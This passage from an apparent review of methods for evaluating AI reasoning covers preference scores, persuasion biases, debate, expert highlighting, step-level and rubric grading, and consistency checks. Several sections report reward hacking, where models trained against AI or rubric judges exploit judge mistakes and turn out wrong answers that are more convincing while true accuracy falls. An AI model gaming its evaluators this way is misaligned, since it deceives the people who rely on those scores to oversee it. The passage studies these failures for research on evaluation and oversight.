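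The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected experiment supports using human preference, since training on a score learned from people's votes made a model's answers more accurate. The two results suggest that a preference score works much better when whoever assigns it can check the argument against the facts. This is little help in an open domain, where it is often unclear which facts to check.

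In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked directly at how explanations affect readers. They gave school-leavers AI answers to very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The five groups of 25 participants saw different kinds of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
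|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by 14, while the full reasoning text did not change acceptance of wrong answers. These results only partly support their conclusion that both kinds of text persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The groups were also small enough that differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

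Another of their results is more troubling for using preference to test reasons, because participants favoured the explanations that were less likely to be faithful. When asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the answering model had produced. The reasoning texts may not be faithful either, but the one-sided arguments could have described the answering model's process only by luck.

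Readers also miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read reasoning with deliberate flaws and had the most difficulty spotting omissions. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. People evaluating rationales could therefore miss the flaw that Bench-Capon found in his networks, which was an omission. A written rationale that covers only four of the benefit's six conditions contains nothing false for a reader to object to.

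### Length and style

An argument's presentation can influence people even when they see all the relevant facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories that have known solutions. Two language models each accused a different suspect, and 369 people decided who was guilty. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches using jargon, fallacies, extra length, or repeated emphasis on early information. Sometimes they rewrote the side accusing the real culprit, and sometimes the other.

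The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Lengthening the text also added a supporting reason, so people may have been right to give the extra length some weight.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so the average effect of a long or jargon-filled argument is probably smaller than the one they measured. But training a model against a preference score applies the same kind of selection, because it favours whichever responses score highest.

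A reward model can give longer answers higher scores without learning to do so from people's choices. Wu swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in half of the training pairs, which removed all information about what people preferred. The resulting model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

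### Training a model against the score

A reward model that scores most rationales correctly can still fail badly when developers use it to search for high-scoring ones. Suppose 1% of a model's rationales contain a flaw that causes the reward model to score them above all the others. If a developer generates 64 rationales and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be flawed 47% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 is flawed.

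Wu ran a search of this kind with reward models trained on partly swapped labels. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest from larger and larger groups of them. Wu judged the chosen answers using a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the search improved the answers, and with half of them swapped it did no better than a random pick. Yet the score from the reward model doing the picking kept rising as the groups grew, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen what looked like steady progress.

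In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The reward kept going up, but accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Because the reward was an AI judge's verdict on correctness, the result doesn't transfer directly to scores learned from human choices. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports a similar effect, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to AI judges without changing true accuracy.

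Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because mathematics problems have known answers. They point out that without such answers a developer can't tell when to stop, which is the situation in an open domain.

A tester who only measures a finished model isn't training it against her score, so she avoids the worst of this. But most language models have been trained on human preferences. If her readers share the weaknesses of the people whose choices trained the model, it may already be good at exploiting those weaknesses.

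### Whose preference, and why should it count?

Preference also differs from person to person. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time.

Averaging can hide the reason for such disagreement. Suppose readers compare a long, a medium and a short rationale. Half of them like detail and rank the rationales long, medium, short. The other half want brevity and rank them the opposite way. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between pairs can't identify such groups, and that identifying them requires people to rank at least three answers. In the example, the rankings reveal the groups because nobody puts the medium rationale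 first. A tester can then decide which group to follow, but she can't base that decision on the data alone.

Even if she solved all these problems and her score matched the choices of careful, well-informed readers who agreed with one another, it would still record what people choose, whereas soundness is about how they ought to reason. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make a more general argument of this kind in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They hold that developers should align AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

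Where there are rules, readers can clearly prefer bad reasoning. If most readers preferred refusals of the hospital-visit benefit that mention the applicant's rudeness, rudeness would still be irrelevant. Even without rules, a teacher who can't define a good argument will probably call it a mistake if she discovers that she has been favouring long essays, and mark them again. Her response counts against the argument that, when there is no rule for readers to get wrong, good reasoning is just the reasoning people prefer.

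The defender could answer that only considered preferences count, meaning those people would keep after reflection. Xing's Δ is a quantity of this sort.

Considered preferences are a better standard than raw choices, but using them requires some domain knowledge. To judge whether a reader would keep a choice after reflection, the tester must know, for example, that length is irrelevant or that the reader should have checked a quotation. This is still far less knowledge than a complete rule would require.

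### Can experts, critics and debates help people judge?

Much of the evidence against preference comes from people judging material they couldn't properly assess alone. Better-equipped judges, such as experts, might do better. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But using experts as the standard assumes their judgement is sound, and in an open domain a tester can check this only against other experts.

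Experts can also help by explaining. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of an AI prediction that was sometimes wrong. They got 48.5% right with the prediction alone, 55.5% when they also had an expert's explanation, and 72.5% when the explanation came from a language model instead. The model's explanations also raised the rate at which people rejected wrong predictions from 27.5% to 47.5%. These results for one-sided explanations are much better than those Palod and colleagues found, possibly because readers can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the question's text, while hard physics problems require knowledge that the participants lacked.

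Another approach is to show the judge an opposing argument. In the study by Palod and colleagues, judges accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. Debate extends this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its flaws.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real but modest improvement, since guessing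 would give 50%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Debate was less reliable for AI judges. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas were more accurate than human judges when both used debate to assess disputed claims about COVID-19 (78.5% versus 70.1%).

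Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

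Critics can also help during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. They had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which exploited the same weakness in the judge that the critic was meant to protect against.

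It is uncertain how far these results carry over to open domains. All of these experiments measured success against known answers, and most checked only whether an answer was right, not the reasons for it. Kenton and colleagues even told their judge to ignore the quality of the reasoning. The critiques that worked best for Elasky and colleagues gave the judge something to check, such as an input that made a program fail. If a critic objects that an essay's argument is shallow, the judge can't run a test to confirm it.

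Even so, a critique identifies a specific fault in a rationale, which a vote does not do. It might point out a counterargument that the essay never answers, and an expert can then check the essay to see whether the critic is right.

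## Can experts mark reasons or write criteria case by case?

To check whether an essay leaves a counterargument unanswered, an expert only needs to know about that essay. This is much easier than stating a general rule. A judge who couldn't write down what reasonable care requires can still say which facts matter in a case about a farmer's pond. A tester could collect such judgements one case at a time and compare a model's reasons with them.

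Researchers have asked experts to highlight the passages that justify a decision, label each step of a written argument, or write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. In some studies, a language model does this work instead.

### Highlighting the evidence

Marked evidence consists of the passages an annotator highlights as justification for a decision. A tester uses an explanation tool to find the words that most influenced the model's output, then measures how much they overlap with the highlighted words.

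The raw overlap looks better than it is, because most words in a long file matter to nobody. Suppose two lawyers each highlight 20 words of a 100-word file and have eight words in common. They agree on 76 words: the eight that both highlighted and the 68 that neither did. But two people who each highlighted 20 words at random would agree on 68 words on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

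For the two lawyers it is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Real lawyers may do no better. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, along with the articles each applicant had invoked. For each article, they predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the text behind their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, the kappa for agreement between their highlights averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

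Vague instructions explain some of the disagreement. On Article 6, the right to a fair trial, kappa averaged 0.15, compared with 0.26 on the other articles. Article 6 has many parts, and the experts didn't know which one the applicant had relied on. Agreement was also lower when the statement of facts had more paragraphs. Clearer instructions would probably help, but agreement was low even on the other articles.

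Such disagreement makes it hard to say which words a model should highlight. Xu and colleagues tested six classifiers that predict the court's decisions. The classifiers' most influential words matched one expert's highlights with a kappa of about 0.12 and the other's with a kappa just under 0.10, both well below the experts' agreement with each other. Three of the classifiers also read the text of the article in question. They predicted the decisions better than the other three but matched the experts' highlights hardly any better.

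### Does the model depend on those passages?

Agreement with human highlights measures only plausibility, because a tool can highlight words that lawyers find relevant even if the model did not use them. Researchers therefore also calculate two measures from the model's output. Sufficiency is the share of the model's confidence that remains when it is given only the highlighted passages. Comprehensiveness is the share that it loses when someone deletes those passages.

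Suppose a classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90 when it reads the whole case, 0.80 when it reads only the highlighted passages, and 0.70 when it reads everything else. With every word masked, it gives 0.50. The text as a whole therefore adds 0.40, and both measures are fractions of that:

sufficiency = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

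The highlighted passages alone produce three quarters of the added confidence. Deleting them removes only half of that confidence, so other passages must carry some of the same information. Neither calculation involves any law, so if the classifier had learned to rely on the applicant's nationality, a tool that highlighted the nationality would score well on both.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, compared these measures with a lawyer's opinion. They trained a classifier on human rights cases, half of which were violations, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. They then used two techniques to extract its reasons. MaRC searches for the best set of words to keep. ISR tries several explanation tools on each case and keeps the selection that best preserves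 the classifier's prediction. A lawyer read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

| Source of the passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the lawyer's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

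MaRC was the only technique in the study that clearly beat random choice on both measures, partly because its search rewards passages that preserve the prediction and whose removal undoes it. The lawyer still rejected most of its selections. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting a violation differ substantially from those of legal experts.

That conclusion is plausible, but many of the passages were scraps such as "stated that, based", or a date without its sentence. A second lawyer, who highlighted the same ten cases by hand, chose 91 long passages, while MaRC produced 168 fragments with more words in total. A lawyer who sees half a sentence can't tell whether the classifier relied on bad reasons or MaRC broke up good ones. In either case, good scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not mean that a lawyer would recognise a reason in the text.

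A model can also be built to predict from only the words it highlights. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses models with two parts. A generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words, about a tenth of them in the paper's experiments on film reviews. A predictor then receives only those words, with the rest replaced by zeros. If an expert's highlights match the selection, they match what the predictor used, which partly answers the objection about plausibility. But the generator's reasons for selecting those words remain unknown. In principle, it could select a comma for every review it classifies as favourable and a full stop for every other review. The generator would then be making the actual decision, and the predictor would only be reading it from the punctuation.

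Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match does not show how the facts combine. Highlights share this weakness with SHAP's lists of influential inputs.

Experts could provide more if the tester asked them what would change their minds. If a lawyer says she would no longer find a violation without the paragraph about the missing defence counsel, the tester has two versions of the case and the right answer to both. A dedicated test set consists of such pairs, but the lawyer would have to answer again for each new case.

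### Labelling each step

Language models write out arguments, so an expert can also label each step. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writing 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16. An expert labeling the steps would catch both mistakes.

Developers use such labels to train automatic judges called process reward models. People or stronger models label the steps of many solutions, and developers train the judge to predict each step's label. It can then score unlabelled solutions. Researchers test these judges by planting errors. They change a step so that it no longer follows from the earlier ones, or delete a step that the argument needs, and check whether the judge detects and locates the error.

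Advani measured how often small models reach correct answers through flawed steps. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters answered mathematical word problems, school science questions, and questions that require facts from several documents. Three language models scored every step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning.

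The averaging makes this percentage hard to interpret. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while one with a wrong step out of ten scores 0.9 and passes, even if that step invalidates the argument. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.657.

Advani then trained a much smaller and faster classifier to flag flawed solutions, and it reached an F1 score of 0.86 on new ones. Its input was a numerical summary of the text plus seven features such as the number of steps. It can't check a multiplication, so when it correctly flags a flawed solution, it is probably relying on what such solutions tend to look like rather than finding the error.

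Different ways of scoring steps may not measure the same thing. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had a language model rate solutions for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, and compared its ratings with those of a process reward model. The correlation was only 0.15 across all the solutions, but 0.78 among those in which the models that wrote them had been most confident. The language model's ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of human annotators, but it was given the correct answer, which no judge in an open domain would have.

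Step labels work best in mathematics, where a competent reader can check a line of algebra without knowing the rest of the solution. In medicine it is less clear what a correct step is. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, ask whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They don't require it to follow strictly from the earlier steps, because doctors often reason from probabilities. Two good doctors could disagree about whether an inference is defensible. Step labels also can't mark a dangerous diagnosis that the model never considered, because there is no step to label, so someone has to know in advance that the diagnosis belonged there.

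Little is known about how well step-level judges work on clinical text. Jiang and colleagues note that the general methods they draw on have not been validated directly on such text, and they have not yet tested their own rubric for agreement between clinicians.

The nearest equivalent in law labels issues instead of steps. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of issues. Each tree has the claim at the top, for example that an insurer must pay for a death. The issue below it is whether the contract covered the death, and the issue below that is whether the cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. Each issue comes with the court's conclusion, so a grader can check whether a model's argument raises the issue and resolves it as the court did. The argument earns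 up to five points for the right final order, two for raising the issues and three for resolving them correctly.

Two groups of lawyers scored answers to 44 of these cases and agreed far more than the human rights experts did, at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.24. The study's design explains much of the difference. The court had already decided which issues mattered, whereas the human rights experts had to choose the relevant text themselves. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge had discretion over the outcome, which is where the law resembles an open domain.

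### A rubric for one question

A rubric can cover omissions, because its author lists in advance what a good answer should contain. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for the score:

score = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

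A lawyer might write the following rubric for scoring rationales about whether the farmer must fence his pond. The last two columns show how one invented rationale scores.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs how likely a child is to fall in | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Compares the danger with the cost of a fence | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Considers a cheaper precaution, such as a warning sign | +4 | No | 0 |
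| Treats an accident as proof of carelessness | −6 | Yes | 0 |

Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 24, so the rationale scores 14/24, or 0.58. A blank page would score 0.25 because it does not contain the fault.

The lawyer could write this rubric without a rule for negligence, which is why rubrics are attractive in open domains. But two rationales can reach opposite conclusions and both get full marks, if both compare the danger with the cost and only one finds that the danger outweighs it. The rubric lists what to consider in this case but not how to weigh it, and it doesn't cover cases about other ponds.

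### Do judges apply rubrics as experts would?

Checking thousands of answers against long lists of criteria takes a lot of work, so a language model usually judges whether each criterion is met. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) tested this in law and finance. For the study, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions inspired by their own work, along with 19,356 criteria weighted from −10 to +10. Two experts and several candidate judge models then graded the answers to 101 of the questions.

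In *FinResearchBench II*, a 2026 benchmark of financial research reports, three analysts with about ten years' experience and three language models applied criteria to reports, making 4,052 decisions in all. The table compares agreement between judges and experts in these studies and the study of Korean judgments. The last row uses Krippendorff's alpha and the others Cohen's kappa, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

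| Study | Field | Judges with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Finance | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Lee and colleagues, stronger judges | Korean law | 0.62–0.74 | 0.87 |

Two other benchmarks had similar results. On open-ended legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.589 between its judge and three legal experts, who agreed on 79.4% of decisions. In *ICBCBench* (2026), model judges and financial experts preferred the same report in 72.9% of comparisons, more often than the experts agreed with each other, although the researchers had first removed some inconsistent human ratings.

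In two of the three studies in the table, then, a good language model applied an expert's criteria about as consistently as another expert did. In the Korean cases, the lawyers were stricter than the model. The model judge that Lee and colleagues examined most closely tended to give credit for a legal concept that was only similar to the right one.

These figures measure how well judges and experts apply a list, but a list that is easy to apply can still be wrong. Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review the criteria, and they endorsed 93.9% of them. But approving a colleague's list is easier than writing the same one. If two lawyers wrote rubrics for the pond independently, one might leave out the warning sign and the other the cost of the fence, yet each might approve the other's criteria. The human rights experts' task was closer to writing a list, because they had to pick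 out the relevant facts themselves.

Keeping only the criteria that judges agree on can make the problem worse. *FinResearchBench II* keeps criteria that all three model judges apply the same way. When the judges were not unanimous, the analysts were also divided in 60.2% of cases, so the filter removes many criteria that experts dispute. In an open domain, though, the disputed criteria may be the ones that require expertise, and a rubric without them would be more reliable but less informative.

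### Criteria from a model

Language models can write the criteria too. In Jia, Yang and colleagues' *Open Rubric System* (2026), a model lists the differences between two answers and writes weighted criteria to suit them, following a general guideline on how to choose criteria. A judge compares the answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the weighted average determines which answer wins. Developers can adapt the guideline to a domain by studying cases where the system's verdicts differ from human choices, and experts review the changes.

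Adapting the criteria in this way raised agreement with people's preferences from 80.9% to 82.3% on the Chinese part of the PPE Preference collection. This benchmark has about 1,200 pairs of answers, so the net gain is roughly 17 pairs. It covers more than 40 categories of general requests, and the people who chose between the answers were not judging expert reasoning. The result is modest evidence that criteria for a domain improve the prediction of preferences, but it is not evidence that they improve the assessment of reasons.

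Another comparison in the same experiment showed a larger effect. When the model wrote its criteria from the question alone, agreement was only 75.5%. Anyone who writes a rubric before seeing the answers has to guess how they will go wrong.

### What the criteria leave out

Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be bad. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from automatically generated rubrics in medicine and science. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content made up only 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%, so experts seem to do better but still mostly reward answers for what they contain.

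The researchers then trained a small language model to score well on the medical rubrics, as scored by a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised the ratings for completeness by about one point but lowered those for factual correctness by almost one and for conciseness by nearly three.

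Models made both sets of judgements, so this doesn't prove that a doctor would prefer the untrained version. But the same three judges gave opposite verdicts, which means the rubrics left out something that mattered to the overall assessment. This is much like Spangher and colleagues' articulability gap.

More criteria could narrow the gap, but a rubric would still score only the written rationale. Jiang and colleagues call what they evaluate "expressed clinical reasoning" and warn that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process.

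### Training against a rubric

Developers increasingly use rubric scores as the reward when they train models on tasks without checkable answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + noise

As with preference scores, training can raise the total by raising the bias alone.

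Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this in medicine. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model grade its answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have moved together.

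Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the trained model had newly begun to satisfy according to the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and counted those that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In medicine, the share of these false credits rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the judge had accepted half of what a criterion required. For example, if a criterion required a drug's dose and its side effects, the judge might accept an answer that gave only the dose. At other times it credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted the right general topic in place of the specific point. With a better judge, false credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

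The distortion depends on how the points are distributed. The medical rubrics mostly rewarded content, and the model trained on them learned to write long answers full of claims. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on their scheme for Korean judgments, it reached more correct conclusions but raised fewer of the relevant issues. They suggest that it learned to avoid subtler issues because a mistake about a minor issue can make the judgment's final order wrong, and that order is worth half the points.

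Several remedies help somewhat. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score for the eight-billion-parameter model by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the two judges' scores still differed widely. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training.

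Both groups of researchers relied on stronger judges to notice the problem, and an open domain may have no stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the model should come to write this way without seeing the rubric. The measure closely followed the stronger judges' scores and stopped improving at about the same time. But it compares the model only with its own attempts to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric omits something important.

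Even a tester who only grades finished models needs a rubric that those models haven't been trained on. Akyürek and colleagues therefore published their 1,100 questions but kept another set private, so that they can check whether future models have been trained on the published ones.

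## What can be tested without knowing the right answer?

If a model gives an essay 62 out of 100, then gives it 71 after a tester changes the name at the top from Daniel to Danielle, at least one of the marks is wrong. The tester can know this without a rubric or any opinion about the essay.

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related cases fit together, without requiring the tester to know which answer is right. Software engineers call this technique metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs that have no test oracle, or source of correct answers. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest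 route from B to A. If the program returns two different lengths, it has a bug. The tester can also pick a point on the returned route, ask for the shortest distances from A to that point and from that point to B, and check that they add up to the total.

A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. It specifies how a system's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a particular way. In an example from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a tester replaces a word in a text with a synonym, which should not change how the model classifies the text's sentiment. If the classification does change, the tester has found a likely fault without knowing whether the text was positive or negative. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that someone has to think of the relation only once, and a program can then apply it to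 millions of unlabelled cases.

### Two relations for the hospital-visit benefit

Changing an irrelevant detail in an application for the benefit, such as the applicant's surname, must not change the decision. This is an invariance relation. If a model accepts an applicant, it must still accept her when she has paid one more contribution and nothing else has changed. This is a monotonicity relation, which means that the answer may stay the same or move in only one direction.

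The tester only has to know that contributions count in an applicant's favour, not that the rule requires four out of five. She can also run both checks on every file in the office, including those for which nobody knows the right decision. If the model accepts a woman with three contributions and refuses the same woman with four, it has made a mistake, though the check doesn't show which decision was wrong.

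If a model gives probabilities, they must also be consistent with each other. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% should put the chance of no rain at 70%. It should also give a football team at least as high a chance of getting through the group stage as of winning the tournament.

### Tasks on which nobody knows the answer

Metamorphic testing had mostly dealt with answers that were expensive to obtain. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, extended it to tasks on which people cannot determine the right answer at all, perhaps because the model is better at the task than they are. They state the general form of a check as follows:

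P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are inputs, and f gives the model's answers. People can verify whether the relation P holds between the inputs. If it does, the relation Q must hold between the true answers. If P holds but the model's answers violate Q, the model is wrong about at least one input.

In chess, for example, rotating the board cannot change who is winning if the position has no pawns and no possibility of castling. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of the same position in different orientations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that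 move, it put Black's chance at zero. An amateur can see that these two estimates are inconsistent without being able to say what the position was worth.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead. The table gives the share of question sets on which the forecasts' inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Requirement | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
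|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The models did worst on Bayes' rule, partly because of how the researchers scored it. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold for a strong violation, whereas the negation check allows a difference of 0.2. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.4, B 0.5, B given A 0.8, and A given B 0.5. The two sides are then 0.25 and 0.32, and their difference of 0.07 scores 0.26, a strong violation. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks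 may keep exposing faults as models improve. That may be true, but this scoring makes the table weaker evidence for it.

Both models are long out of date, but it still matters whether a model that improves on one check also improves on the others. The researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both questions together. Strong violations of the negation relation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase relation rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five question sets and may be noise, but there is no sign that greater consistency on negation spread to the other relations.

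Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact in a case rarely changed its prediction. Rewording the fact to which it gave most weight reversed half of its predictions of "no violation", but only 7% of its predictions of a violation. The researchers had checked by hand that the reworded facts meant the same as before, so the classifier must have been responding to wording that has no legal significance. The experiment revealed what influenced the classifier's predictions, and nobody needed to know how the cases should have been decided. The results also show that testing only random changes can miss most of what is wrong.

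They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. For each suspect, they made up ten variants with a clearly better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. The model was much more consistent here than in its forecasts. The researchers think this is because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. They add that such a rule need not be legally correct.

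### A model that always answers "eligible"

The simplest program ignores the file and answers "eligible" to every application. It passes both checks for the hospital-visit benefit on every file, because neither changing the surname nor adding an extra contribution changes its decision. Yet it would pay the benefit to people who don't qualify, such as children and millionaires.

A forecasting program can also pass these tests by answering "50%" to every question, even though its answers contain no information about the future. It satisfies the negation relation because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, the paraphrase relation because its answer never changes, and Bayes' rule because both sides of P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) are always 0.25.

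A consistency check can therefore reveal unsound reasoning, but a model can pass any number of these checks and still reason unsoundly. Real models are rarely as bad as these two programs, but less obvious faults can also go undetected. For example, a network that ignores age and distance and checks only the other four of the benefit's six conditions would also satisfy both relations.

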